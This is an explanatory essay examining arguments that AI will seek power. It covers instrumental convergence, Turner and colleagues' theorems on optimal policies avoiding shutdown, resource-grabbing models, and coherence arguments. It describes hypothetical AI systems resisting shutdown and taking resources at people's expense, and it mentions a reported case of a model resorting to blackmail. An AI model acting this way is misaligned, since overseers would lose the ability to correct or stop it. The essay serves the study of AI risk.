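# Optimality and Coherence Assumptions in Arguments that AI Will Seek Power

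## The power-seeking argument and the ideal agents it assumes

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with many different final goals would find the same means useful, such as survival, money and computing power. Writers on AI risk use it to argue that advanced AI systems will seek power, meaning they will act to gain or keep the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, possibly at people's expense. The standard example is a machine whose only goal is to play chess. Nobody gave it the goal of surviving, but it can't play chess if it is switched off, so if it plans well enough, it has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

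Some of the best-known versions of the power-seeking argument are about ideal agents, which always pick the best available action or make choices that all fit a single consistent scale of value. No real system is like that, so it is unclear what a theorem about ideal agents implies about real ones. The conclusion may hold roughly for systems that are roughly ideal, or it may hold only above some capability threshold, in which case nothing follows from the argument about systems below it. People already cite the behavior of existing AI systems for and against the argument, and some of them must be wrong about what that behavior is evidence of.

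### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) set out the argument in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper for a conference on general AI in early 2008. He claims that certain "drives" will appear in "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design", where a drive is a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it. He reasons that a system with a goal will pursue it better if it understands and improves itself. Before it rewrites its own code, it has to be clear about its goal, since a careless edit could spoil everything it does afterwards. So it will make the goal explicit and protect it from tampering. It will also protect itself, and it will gather resources, because more time, space, matter and energy help with almost any goal.

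Omohundro never specified how advanced a system must be to count as sufficiently advanced, and the wording varies. In *AGI-08 Talk*, which accompanied the paper, Omohundro (2009) made the claim about "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system" and included all the systems discussed at the conference, which would become powerful enough by learning and improving themselves. One step in the talk requires much less of a system. Omohundro said that a system will see the need to spell out its goals if it has "at least some ability to model the future effects of its actions".

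Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, later gave a more graded version of the argument, which considers systems that do as well as their limited computing power allows. As computing power grows, the best design changes from fixed responses to simple learning, then to deliberation and self-improvement, and finally to full rationality. Systems that are powerful enough show all the drives. Weaker systems already have the motives but may not be able to act on them fully, and Omohundro expected them to pursue resources and improvements until they could.

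Omohundro (2016) thought the core of the argument was very simple, reporting in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that a nine-year-old nephew could explain it to friends. But the argument assumes that the machine has some representation of its own shutdown. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, objects that a chess program cannot act outside the space it searches, however much computing power it has. This is right about chess programs, which have played far better than any human for years without ever trying to prevent their own shutdown. The objection does not apply to a robot that plans about the physical world, which is what Omohundro had in mind. But it does mean that "sufficiently powerful" has to include breadth of understanding as well as strength at the task.

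The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that certain things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. The thesis applies to agents "as long as they possess a sufficient level of intelligence", where intelligence roughly means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. In Bostrom's view, the more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to recognize what would serve its goals, so the paper concentrates on a hypothetical superintelligence that reasons about means far better than any human.

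Bostrom sets other conditions besides intelligence. His argument for self-preservation applies only to agents whose goals extend some way into the future. Accumulating resources may often not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to acquire them easily or that competes with others of similar power.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that Bostrom's sentence joins two claims. The first, which Thorstad calls Goal Realization, is that certain things would help with a wide range of goals. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. An agent's abilities hardly matter to Goal Realization, since staying switched on helps a chess program win games whether or not the program can represent that fact. They matter a great deal to Goal Pursuit, because the agent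 has to notice that something is useful and find a way to get it. Even then, the agent's other concerns may keep it from trying. To use the paper's example, money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank.

### Policies, rewards and utilities

Researchers need a model of an agent to prove anything about what agents would pursue. The usual one comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from numerical rewards. For example, a hypothetical cleaning robot can be in three states: cleaning, docked at its charger, or stranded with a flat battery. While cleaning, it can either continue, with a 20 percent chance at each step that its battery dies and strands it permanently, or go to the dock, from which it always returns to cleaning.

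The states, the actions and the probabilities of moving between states make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. A *reward function* gives a number to each state, say 1 for a step spent cleaning and 0 for a step in either of the other states. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each state. This robot has only two possible policies, always carrying on or always docking after one step of cleaning. The *discount rate*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ^*t*.

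An *optimal policy* is one that no other policy beats for the given reward function and discount rate. If *V* is the total discounted reward that the robot can expect when it starts out cleaning, then:

- for carrying on, *V* = 1 + 0.8γ*V*, which gives *V* = 1/(1 − 0.8γ);
- for docking, *V* = 1 + γ²*V*, which gives *V* = 1/(1 − γ²).

At γ = 0.9, carrying on is worth about 3.6 and docking about 5.3, so the optimal policy is to keep the battery charged. At γ = 0.5, carrying on is worth about 1.7 and docking about 1.3, so the optimal policy is to clean until the battery dies. The reward function doesn't reward survival, but the far-sighted optimal robot still preserves itself because it can't clean once it is stranded. This is a simple example of Omohundro's argument, and the short-sighted robot shows that the argument depends on conditions such as how much the agent values future reward.

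In economics, a *utility function* assigns each possible outcome a number according to how desirable it is. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable the action makes each outcome. Omohundro's example from 2013 is Israel's Iron Dome missile defense, which uses two $50,000 missiles for each interception, while many incoming rockets are cheap and inaccurate. Suppose interceptors never miss and a rocket has a 1 percent chance of doing $5 million of damage. The expected loss is $50,000, so spending $100,000 to prevent it is a waste. If the chance is 10 percent, the expected loss is $500,000 and the system should fire.

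An *expected utility maximizer* is an agent whose choices all maximize the expected value of some utility function. An agent that follows an optimal policy in an MDP is one, with the discounted sum of rewards as its utility. Omohundro used theorems from economics to argue that an agent that isn't an expected utility maximizer must sometimes behave inconsistently, and that designers of important systems will want to avoid this inconsistency.

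These agents are idealized mostly in their ability to calculate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes the perfectly rational agent of economics as having complete information about its options, perfect foresight of their consequences, and the means to solve an optimization problem that is usually complex. An optimal policy in an MDP can rely on correct probabilities instead of perfect foresight, but finding it still requires solving the optimization problem. Omohundro estimates that with *S* possible sensations, *A* possible actions and *N* steps to plan for, a straightforward computation takes on the order of *N* × *S*^*N* × *A*^*N* operations. If all three are ten, that is about 10²¹ operations for a problem much simpler than crossing a street, so real systems have to approximate.

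### Where a language model fits

Developers train language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, in two broad stages. In the first, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers predicts each word, or fragment of a word, in a huge body of text from the ones before it. After "The capital of France is", it gives a probability to every possible continuation, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually came next.

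The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers or works through tasks, and each attempt gets a score. The score may come from human raters, from another model that imitates them, or from an automatic check, such as running a program's tests. Training then makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

The trained language model is a policy in a thin sense. The state is the text so far, the action is the next word, and the network gives a probability for each action. It is harder to say what goal, if any, the model pursues. The first stage of training rewards only good predictions of what people wrote, not outcomes in the world, and people write for every sort of purpose. The second stage has a reward function, but the finished model runs without it. The model may have adopted something like that reward as a goal, or it may have learned a large collection of habits that happened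 to score well. Training also stops well short of an optimal policy for the reward.

A utility function is even harder to find in a language model, because developers don't write one in and what the model appears to aim at depends heavily on the prompt. The same model will argue for a plan under one prompt and against it under another. Thorstad observes that many arguments for Goal Pursuit assume that AI systems have goals and optimize them, often in something like the expected-utility sense, and that this assumption may not be obvious. People can agree on every fact about how developers built a language model and still disagree about whether a theorem on optimal policies is relevant to it.

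### Stated and implied thresholds

Omohundro's "sufficiently advanced" and Bostrom's "sufficient level of intelligence" are stated thresholds. Both authors hold that the prediction applies from some level of ability upward, but neither says where that level lies. A threshold can also be implied, when a reader takes an idealization literally. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that in environments with certain symmetries, optimal policies for most reward functions keep options open. The paper explicitly makes no claim about when large-scale power-seeking by AI could become plausible, and limits its results to optimal policies in finite Markov decision processes. It therefore states no threshold, but a reader who asks which systems the theorem covers finds only perfect ones, and may decide that it applies to nothing, or to some future system that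 is close enough to perfect.

Neither conclusion follows from the idealization alone. An assumption can make a proof work without being necessary for the result. For example, a calculation that assumes a frictionless slope is nearly right for an icy one. The cleaning robot gives some idea of how inaccurate an agent can be and still preserve itself. At γ = 0.9, docking is the better policy whenever the risk of a flat battery is above 10 percent per step, and the true risk is 20 percent. A robot that estimated the risk at 12 percent, or at 60, would be badly wrong but would still dock and preserve itself, but one that estimated it at 5 percent would run its battery flat. The threshold for self-preservation is therefore well below perfect accuracy, and finding it requires analyzing how imperfect robots behave.

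This affects how to interpret the behavior of the first widely used chatbots, from late 2022 onward. In ordinary use, they did not resist when people ended a conversation, and they did not hoard resources. Nate Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, summarizes the conclusion critics drew from this: language models "turned out to be not very want-y", and the people who had expected agents should change their minds.

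Soares replies that the models of 2023 were below a threshold of ability. They were poor at long tasks such as large, novel engineering projects. Soares holds that the ability to finish such tasks comes together with wanting, in the behaviorist sense of bringing about an outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. If so, chatbots that lacked this ability could not test the power-seeking argument. One commenter on Soares's post thought there was less to explain, arguing that wanting is a spectrum and that the language models of the time, with suitable prompting and training, were already on it.

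How strongly those chatbots' lack of power-seeking counts against instrumental convergence depends on the version of the claim. If the claim is that the drives appear in systems of any design that can model the effects of their actions to some extent, the chatbots are at least weak evidence against it, because a 2023 chatbot could explain quite well why a chess robot might resist shutdown. They are weaker evidence against Bostrom's version, which was mainly about a superintelligence. They are no evidence against the optimal-policy theorems by themselves, since nobody thinks those chatbots were optimal.

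A theory that applies only above some threshold is hard to refute if nobody says where the threshold is. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a similar criticism of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Soares and the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. They call a theory of deep learning "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems and no testable ones about earlier systems. Their criticism is fair if "sufficiently advanced" means only "advanced enough to show the drives".

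The complaint has less force against Bostrom and the later Omohundro, who both made claims about agents that fall short of the ideal. If agents recognize useful means more often as they become more intelligent, then more capable models should seek power more often than less capable ones when their goals and circumstances make power useful. If weaker systems are driven to increase their resources, some of that behavior should appear early. Soares's position also implies a trend, but with the length of the tasks a model can finish rather than with its general intelligence.

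Yudkowsky and Soares also discount friendly chatbots because developers train these models to imitate people and then to be pleasant to customers, which makes a model's claims to be friendly weak evidence about its internal state. This problem remains even if models become more capable. It also applies to evidence for their own side, such as the case of a model resorting to blackmail that they cite in the book's online appendix, because a network that has learned from a lot of fiction about scheming computers can imitate those too.

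## The argument that highly capable agents behave like optimal policies

Nobody expects a trained system to follow an exactly optimal policy, so applying theorems about optimal policies to real systems needs some defense. The best defense is that training is meant to bring policies closer to the optimum. In small problems, where a program can keep a table entry for every state, some reinforcement learning algorithms provably reach an optimal policy if they run for long enough. Large neural networks have no such guarantee. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, but add that the field is working to bring them closer. If optimal policies seek power, a developer who is counting on stopping short of the optimum needs a reason to think that power-seeking appears only at or very near it.

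Optimal behavior can also be easier to predict than a mediocre agent's. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, compare predicting it to predicting a chess game against a much stronger program. A weak player can't guess the program's next move but can be fairly sure the program will win.

A very capable agent might resemble an optimal one in avoiding shutdown. If most goals go better when the agent stays switched on, and people can easily see this, then a system that plans better than people should be able to see it too. It only has to avoid an obvious mistake, not find the best possible plan. This step from "optimal" to "very capable" is plausible, but it isn't a theorem, and it assumes that the system has a goal and makes plans to reach it.

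### An earlier model with resources built in

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model a universe divided into regions. At each step an agent acts in every region, and the actions it can take in a region depend on the resources it assigns there. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. The agent's utility is the sum of separate utilities for the final state of each region, and the agent always follows a strategy with the highest total. Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask what happens to a region that doesn't affect the agent's utility, which might be the region where people live.

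Suppose the agent can collect resources there and eventually recover whatever it used to get them, just as solar panels eventually generate as much energy as it took to make them. Collecting the resources can't leave the agent worse off, because with more resources it can still do everything it could do before. So at least one optimal strategy includes collecting them.

The stronger result, that *every* optimal strategy interferes with the region, needs a further condition. The region's resources must make possible some strategy worth more than *u*, the best outcome the agent can get elsewhere without them. If the agent does care about the region, and the region's best and worst states differ in value by at most Δ*u*, that strategy must be worth more than *u* + Δ*u*. For example, if the agent can get 100 elsewhere without the resources and 130 with them, it will interfere with a region whose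 best and worst states differ by at most 20. If they differ by 40, the theorem doesn't settle whether the agent will interfere.

The paper's toy example is a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a string of *m* bits. The agent can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit to flip a bit, and it wants as many 1s as possible, with more weight on some regions than on others. If one region has no weight and there are at least *m* zeros elsewhere, every optimal strategy burns all of that region's bits or all but one. If the region does have weight, the agent still changes it, either by setting its bits to 1 or by burning them.

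In this model, the agent will take the resources on Earth, however much is available elsewhere, unless taking them uses more resources than it yields. This is a reply to people who expect powerful machines to ignore humanity because space has so much more energy to offer. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that each square meter of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. The agent will trade with people only while it gains more from trade than from force.

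All of this depends on extra resources allowing higher utility. The agent also maximizes exactly, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that this comes close to assuming it is omniscient. They are confident that a powerful enough approximate maximizer would strip the region too, "if it could figure out how to do so". But they say their model is not suited to working out when an agent with limited abilities would start.

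### Power as average optimal value

Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, wanted to drop the condition about resources. He called it "a big assumption" in his blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (2019), because it is unclear what counts as a resource and why a utility function must depend on any. In *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (2019), he started instead from an MDP without a reward function and asked what the layout of the environment alone implies about optimal behavior. In 2021, Turner and four co-authors published a heavily rewritten version of this paper with more general theorems.

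In a small example from the blog post, an agent at *start* can go to *candy*, where it stays forever, or to *wait*. From *wait* it can go to *chocolate* or *hug*, and it stays forever in whichever it picks.

A *visit distribution* records how much discounted time a policy spends in each state. The policy that waits and then hugs spends 1 in *start*, γ in *wait* and γ² + γ³ + … = γ²/(1 − γ) in *hug*. The policy's value under a given reward function is the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by its state's reward. There are three visit distributions from *start*, and they describe everything the agent can do here, whatever its goal is.

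In larger environments, some visit distributions are *dominated*, meaning they are never the single best choice under any reward function. Turner compares this to choosing between chocolate and bananas. However much someone likes each, taking half of each is never strictly better than taking all of whichever they like more. Dominated distributions therefore don't add to what an agent can achieve.

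Turner writes the formal measure of power in capitals to keep it apart from the everyday idea. For a state *s* and a discount rate γ,

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *R* is a reward function, *V*(*s*) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy for *R* collects from *s* onward, and E is the average over some distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and can't change that reward. The factor in front turns the total into an average reward per step.

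Suppose each state has an independent random reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. At *candy* the agent collects the same reward *c* forever, so *V* = *c*/(1 − γ). Subtracting *c* leaves *c* × γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives *c*. The average of *c* is 1/2, so the POWER of *candy* is 1/2.

At *wait*, an optimal agent moves to whichever of *chocolate* and *hug* has the higher reward. After the same cancellation, POWER at *wait* is the average of the larger of two random rewards. The chance that both fall below *x* is *x*², so the larger one has density 2*x*, and its average is the integral of 2*x*² from 0 to 1, which is 2/3. Turner and colleagues derive the same values in a small example, 1/2 for a terminal state and 2/3 for a state with two lasting options. With *n* lasting options one step away, POWER is *n*/(*n* + 1), so it approaches 1 as options are added.

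Delay reduces POWER. Suppose one state leads directly to two lasting options, while another leads to three, but only after an extra step. The first has POWER 2/3. The second has (1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 3/4, which is larger only if γ is above 2/3. Turner illustrates this with two roommates who agree that one will pick today's ice cream shop and the other will pick where they live next year. Which of them has more power depends on how far ahead you look. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the power-seeking thesis but doubts its predictive value, partly because of the more general problem that an agent's options can't always be ranked by power.

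An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER, but it need not be optimal. In the candy example, waiting is better whenever the reward at *candy* is below (1 − γ) times the reward at *wait* plus γ times the better of the two rewards behind it. Because the reward at *candy* is uniform on [0, 1], the probability that waiting is better equals the average of that sum, (1 − γ)/2 + 2γ/3 = 1/2 + γ/6. This probability is 1/2 for a completely short-sighted agent (γ = 0). For a very farsighted agent (γ near 1), waiting is optimal for about two-thirds of reward functions, and taking the candy is optimal for the rest.

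### Permuted reward functions

Independent, identically distributed rewards treat all states alike, unlike the rewards in real tasks. With a different distribution, anything can look like a convergent goal. If only candy is ever rewarded, for example, every reward function favors getting candy. Turner and colleagues address this by comparing each reward function with versions that assign the same rewards to different states.

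A *permutation* shuffles the rewards among the states. The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that such shuffles produce. The paper's claim that one action is optimal at least as often as another for "most" reward functions means that, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favor the first action as strictly favor the second. The paper states its results for probability distributions over reward functions, which it permutes in the same way, and a single known reward function is a special case.

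For example, adding a *counter* between *start* and *candy* puts every lasting state two steps from *start*. If a reward function gives 1 to *candy* and 0 to everything else, its orbit has six members, one for each state that could hold the 1. Waiting is better under three of them, with the 1 at *wait*, *chocolate* or *hug*. Going to the counter is better under two, with the 1 at *counter* or *candy*, and the choices tie if the 1 is at *start*. If instead one state is worth 0 and all the others 1, waiting is better in two cases, going to the counter is better in one, and the other three are ties.

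To prove that this always works, we can take any reward function for which the candy side is strictly better and swap the rewards of *counter* and *wait*, and those of *candy* and *chocolate*. The paths to *candy* and *chocolate* then exchange values. Since the path to *candy* was worth more before the swap, the new reward function strictly favors waiting. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so at least as many favor waiting as favor candy. The argument works because the waiting side contains a *copy* of the candy side, meaning that relabeling some states in pairs turns the visit distributions on the candy side into some of those on the waiting side.

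The paper's Proposition 6.6 applies this to POWER. If the visit distributions available from one state contain a copy of the non-dominated ones available from another, then the first state has at least as much POWER for most reward distributions, at every discount rate. Proposition 6.9 applies it to actions. If the options available after one action contain a copy of those available after another, then for most reward distributions the first action is at least as POWER-seeking and at least as likely to be optimal. The POWER result requires that the agent can't return to the state where it chose after taking the second action. The optimality result requires that the agent can reach the states that follow this choice only by taking one of the two actions, or an equivalent one, in the state where it chooses. If the larger set also has extra options that are not dominated, the same claim with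 the two states or actions swapped is false.

Turner gave an everyday example on the podcast AXRP in 2021. Someone who needs things from several shops can phone a friend to ask for a lift, or phone the same friend and end the friendship. Ending the friendship rules out only the lift, so asking for the lift keeps strictly more options open. A person with strange enough goals could still prefer to end the friendship, but at least as many rearranged versions of those goals favor asking for the lift.

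In the interview, Turner called the requirement of an exact copy "pretty delicate". The original candy game, without the counter, doesn't meet it, because candy arrives one step sooner than chocolate could and relabeling the states doesn't change that. So Proposition 6.9 doesn't apply to the game, even though waiting is more likely to be optimal under uniform rewards at any discount rate above zero.

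### Shutdown and Pac-Man

Timing stops mattering if the agent is farsighted enough. Theorem 6.13 is about *average-optimal* policies, which maximize the average reward per step in the long run, so only the share of time they eventually spend in each state matters. In the candy game, the agent can end up with candy forever, chocolate forever or a hug forever. The theorem compares two sets of long-run outcomes. If one set contains a copy of the other, and neither shares any states with the non-dominated outcomes outside both, then for most reward functions average-optimal policies are at least as likely to end up in the larger set. Waiting in the candy game leaves two outcomes available, while taking candy leaves one, so the theorem applies to this case, which Proposition 6.9 did not cover.

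Turner's blog post applies the same counting to tic-tac-toe, with the opponent's replies built into the rules and the usual reward for winning removed. In one position, one move continues the game and can lead to five different final boards, while each of five other moves ends the game immediately. If rewards are drawn independently from a uniform distribution and the agent is farsighted, the move that continues the game is optimal half the time and each of the others is optimal a tenth of the time.

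Corollary 6.14 applies to any state that the agent can reach and then never leaves, as long as at least one other such state is within reach. For most reward functions, average-optimal policies are at least as likely to end up somewhere else as there, and if there is a third such state, the reverse claim is false. If shutdown is a state of this kind, optimal policies tend to avoid it. This effect can be large. Turner had already shown in 2019 that when rewards are independent and identically distributed and all the non-dominated paths end in single lasting states, each of those states is equally likely to be the best one. If shutdown is one of a hundred such states, it is optimal for one percent of reward functions.

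The only fact about shutdown that the corollary uses is that it is a single state with no way out. The corollary applies equally to any other single lasting state, including one the designers hoped for. The conclusion also depends on modeling shutdown as one state. This is natural from the agent's point of view, since a machine that is off can't do anything. But the world goes on after shutdown, and a model that tracked it would have many shutdown states.

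Turner and colleagues' largest example is the video game Pac-Man, in which the player moves through a maze and dies on touching a ghost. They keep the game's rules but not its score. In the example, a ghost is about to catch the player, who can go left and die or go right and survive. Dying leads permanently to a game-over screen that shows the final position. Surviving keeps many other game-over screens within reach, including all those on later levels, as well as endless loops around the maze. If a reward function makes dying now the best outcome, swapping that screen's reward with the reward of a screen for dying on level 53 produces a reward function that favors staying alive. So average-optimal policies tend to avoid the ghost even though they are not rewarded for playing well.

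Daniel Filan, the interviewer on AXRP, asked what happens if every game ends in the same "game over" screen. Turner agreed that average-optimal policies would then not necessarily prefer to stay alive. If the player must eventually reach that screen, every policy has the same long-run average reward, no matter when the player dies. (If the player can circle the maze forever, there are still other lasting outcomes, and the blog post relies on these.) Filan objected that one wouldn't expect a smart agent to behave this way, and Turner agreed that perfectly farsighted agents are a bad model in that case. Turner suggested studying agents that care a great deal, but not infinitely, about the future, and suspected that a near-copy would be enough for a slightly weaker conclusion. The 2021 paper leaves that for future work.

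### Limits of the theorems

The theorems assume a finite environment whose whole state the agent can see. In most real tasks, the agent can see only part of the state. Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to hold in those tasks too, but didn't prove it.

The definition of "most" gives every rearranged reward function the same weight, but people choose reward functions for a purpose. Anyone can make shutdown optimal by writing a reward function that rewards only shutdown. Turner's blog post responds that if typing random strings usually blew up the computer and killed the typist, nobody would feel safe typing up a thesis just because a thesis isn't a random string. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show how likely a carefully chosen reward function is to be dangerous. The post also acknowledges that the results don't prove that power-seeking is hard to discourage,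 or that it is bad for other agents, which appear in these models only as part of the environment.

Acting optimally also does not always mean seeking POWER. On AXRP, Turner described someone who can teleport to anywhere on Earth except one place, and who could take an extra step to upgrade the teleporter to reach that place too. The upgrade would increase this person's power, but for nearly every destination it would waste time. In an example from an appendix by Turner and colleagues, which uses uniformly distributed rewards, one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3. The second action is still optimal for two-thirds of reward functions, because it is the more direct route to outcomes that both can reach. The first version of the blog post had claimed without qualification that optimal policies tend to seek power. Vanessa Kosoy and Rohin Shah, two AI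 safety researchers, found the mistake, and the later theorems give conditions under which the claim is true.

In a review posted under the blog post, the researcher John Wentworth argued that this kind of MDP is poorly suited to studying instrumental convergence, because each state of the world is a single object without parts. That makes it hard to describe resources, competition for them between agents, or which parts of the world an agent controls. Wentworth contrasted this with a real-time strategy game, where thousands of details vary but only a few resource counts matter in the long run, so players with different aims compete for the same resources. Turner agreed. The criticism shows a drawback of removing Benson-Tilsen and Soares's condition. The newer theorems hold without assuming that resources are useful, but for the same reason they can't be used to identify what the resources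 are.

Another reader of the post suggested that the theorems could just as well be reassuring. Optimal policies tend to keep their options open, so perhaps these agents would avoid irreversible changes, which are usually what people fear. Turner replied that in an environment shaped like a branching tree, every policy eventually uses up its options. The reader's point still holds for environments where some branches are reversible, and the exchange shows that the alarm comes mostly from how people interpret the mathematics.

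Turner's interpretation became more cautious. The 2019 paper concludes that the farsighted optimal policies of most reinforcement learning agents in the real world would be "malign". The 2021 paper states that its results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent AI would seek power, and on AXRP Turner said the paper by itself should not change anyone's estimate of the real-world risk by much. In 2023 Turner added a note to the blog post, calling it "practically irrelevant to alignment" because its picture of what reward does in training is unrealistic.

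The 2021 paper also gives an example of how limited ability changes the prediction. Turner and colleagues observe that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to conclude that everyone has the power to win the lottery. They imagine an agent with 10^(10^10) possible actions, half of which take it left and half right. On the left, half the actions lead to one lasting state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third lasting state, one leads to a fourth, and the rest lead to a fifth.

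For an optimal agent with uniform rewards, the right side has more POWER than the left, 3/4 against 2/3, because it leads to three outcomes instead of two. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will practically never find the two rare outcomes on the right. For that agent, the right side has only one outcome and is worth 1/2, so the agent gains more power by going left. Turner and colleagues extend the definition of POWER to such agents by replacing the optimal policy with the best policy the agent knows. By this measure, the agent's POWER at the starting state is 1/2 when it acts at random, 3/4 once it has found the three easy outcomes, and 5/6 once it knows all five. The optimal-policy theorems apply only in the last case.

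## The argument that capable agents must maximize expected utility

The optimal-policy theorems apply to an agent that maximizes a given reward function. People who expect advanced AI systems to resemble such an agent often appeal to *coherence*, meaning that an agent's preferences fit together so that it doesn't knowingly end up worse off by its own standards. According to the coherence argument, a capable enough agent will avoid such losses, and an agent that avoids them must act like an expected utility maximizer.

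Yudkowsky gives his version of the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay for the explanatory website Arbital. He asks why an AI would maximize expected utility just because academics favor that formula. His answer is that any other way of choosing leads to *dominated strategies*, which do strictly worse by the agent's own standards than some other available strategy.

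### Money pumps

Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple, and will pay a cent to swap a fruit for one it prefers (adapted from AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, 2021). If it starts with an apple, it will pay a cent to swap the apple for a quince, another to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple. It then has the apple it started with and three cents less, so it would have done better to refuse every trade. Philosophers call a series of trades like this a *money pump*.

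No set of scores could describe this agent's tastes, because the apple would have to score higher than the pear, the pear higher than the quince, and the quince higher than the apple. Any consistent ranking of the three fruits would stop the pump, and the argument gives no reason to choose one ranking over another.

This simple pump works only on an agent that considers one trade at a time. Suppose the agent knows which offers are coming and that refusing one ends the series. It can foresee that if it trades the quince for the pear, it will then pay to swap the pear for the apple, which it likes less than the quince. So it keeps the quince and has lost only one cent. Its preferences are still circular, but exploiting it would take a more elaborate series of offers.

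Yudkowsky's other examples don't involve anyone exploiting the agent. A hospital administrator has $100 million to spend and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. Suppose the administrator pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one life but turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that saves three. Buying the machine instead would save two more lives and leave $900,000 to spare. If no such improvement is possible, the administrator's choices fit a single price per life, apart from complications with options too large for the remaining budget. For example, the administrator might buy everything that costs less than $500,000 per life saved and nothing that costs more. The administrator doesn't need to have a price in mind, and may find the idea offensive.

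A similar argument applies to probabilities. If an agent thinks a coin has a 60 percent chance of landing heads and a 70 percent chance of landing tails, it will value a bet that pays 0.8 apples either way at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. It will therefore give up a whole apple for a certain 0.8. Arguments in which inconsistent odds lead an agent to accept a guaranteed loss are called *Dutch books*.

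Yudkowsky admits in a footnote that these demonstrations are reasons to expect that a theorem exists, not proofs. The essay relies on a large family of theorems that all lead to expected utility.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known of these theorems in 1947. It is about preferences between *lotteries*, which are lists of possible outcomes with a known probability for each. Write *A* ≽ *B* if the agent likes *A* at least as much as *B*, and *pA* + (1 − *p*)*C* for a lottery that gives *A* with probability *p* and otherwise *C*. The theorem has four axioms:

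- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, *A* ≽ *B* or *B* ≽ *A*, or both. The agent can compare everything.
- **Transitivity:** if *A* ≽ *B* and *B* ≽ *C*, then *A* ≽ *C*.
- **Continuity:** if *A* ≽ *B* ≽ *C*, there is some probability *p* at which the agent is indifferent between *B* and *pA* + (1 − *p*)*C*.
- **Independence:** for any *C* and any *p* above 0, *A* ≽ *B* exactly when *pA* + (1 − *p*)*C* ≽ *pB* + (1 − *p*)*C*. Mixing the same alternative into both options doesn't change which one the agent prefers.

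An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected value of *u*.

When there are finitely many outcomes, the proof constructs *u* by first giving the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. By continuity, every other outcome is as good as some gamble between those two, and the outcome's utility is the chance of getting the best outcome in that gamble. For example, if an apple is best, a quince is worst, and the agent is indifferent between a pear and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of an apple and a 30 percent chance of a quince, then the pear has a utility of 0.7. Independence allows us to replace every outcome in a complicated lottery with its equivalent gamble. The lottery then reduces to a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and the agent prefers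 the lottery with the highest chance of the best outcome.

The gaps between the resulting numbers matter, as well as their order. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, there is a 60 percent chance of rain on a long walk. If getting wet has a utility of 0, carrying an umbrella 5, and staying dry without one 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 4. If the utilities are 2, 4 and 8 instead, taking it has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4. The outcomes are ranked the same way in both cases, but leaving the umbrella is the better choice in the second. The theorem fixes *u* except for its zero point and unit, which can be chosen freely, just as they differ between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

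The theorem proves only that an agent satisfies the four axioms if and only if its preferences fit some utility function. It doesn't show that any agent satisfies the axioms, or that agents that satisfy them calculate utilities. It also doesn't show that violating an axiom loses the agent money, so defenders of the coherence argument have to show this separately for each axiom. Meacham and Weisberg argue in *Rejecting Representationalism* that theorems like this can't by themselves justify maximizing expected utility. Philosophers also dispute whether expected utility theory covers all rational preferences, since people can be averse to risk or unable to compare some goods.

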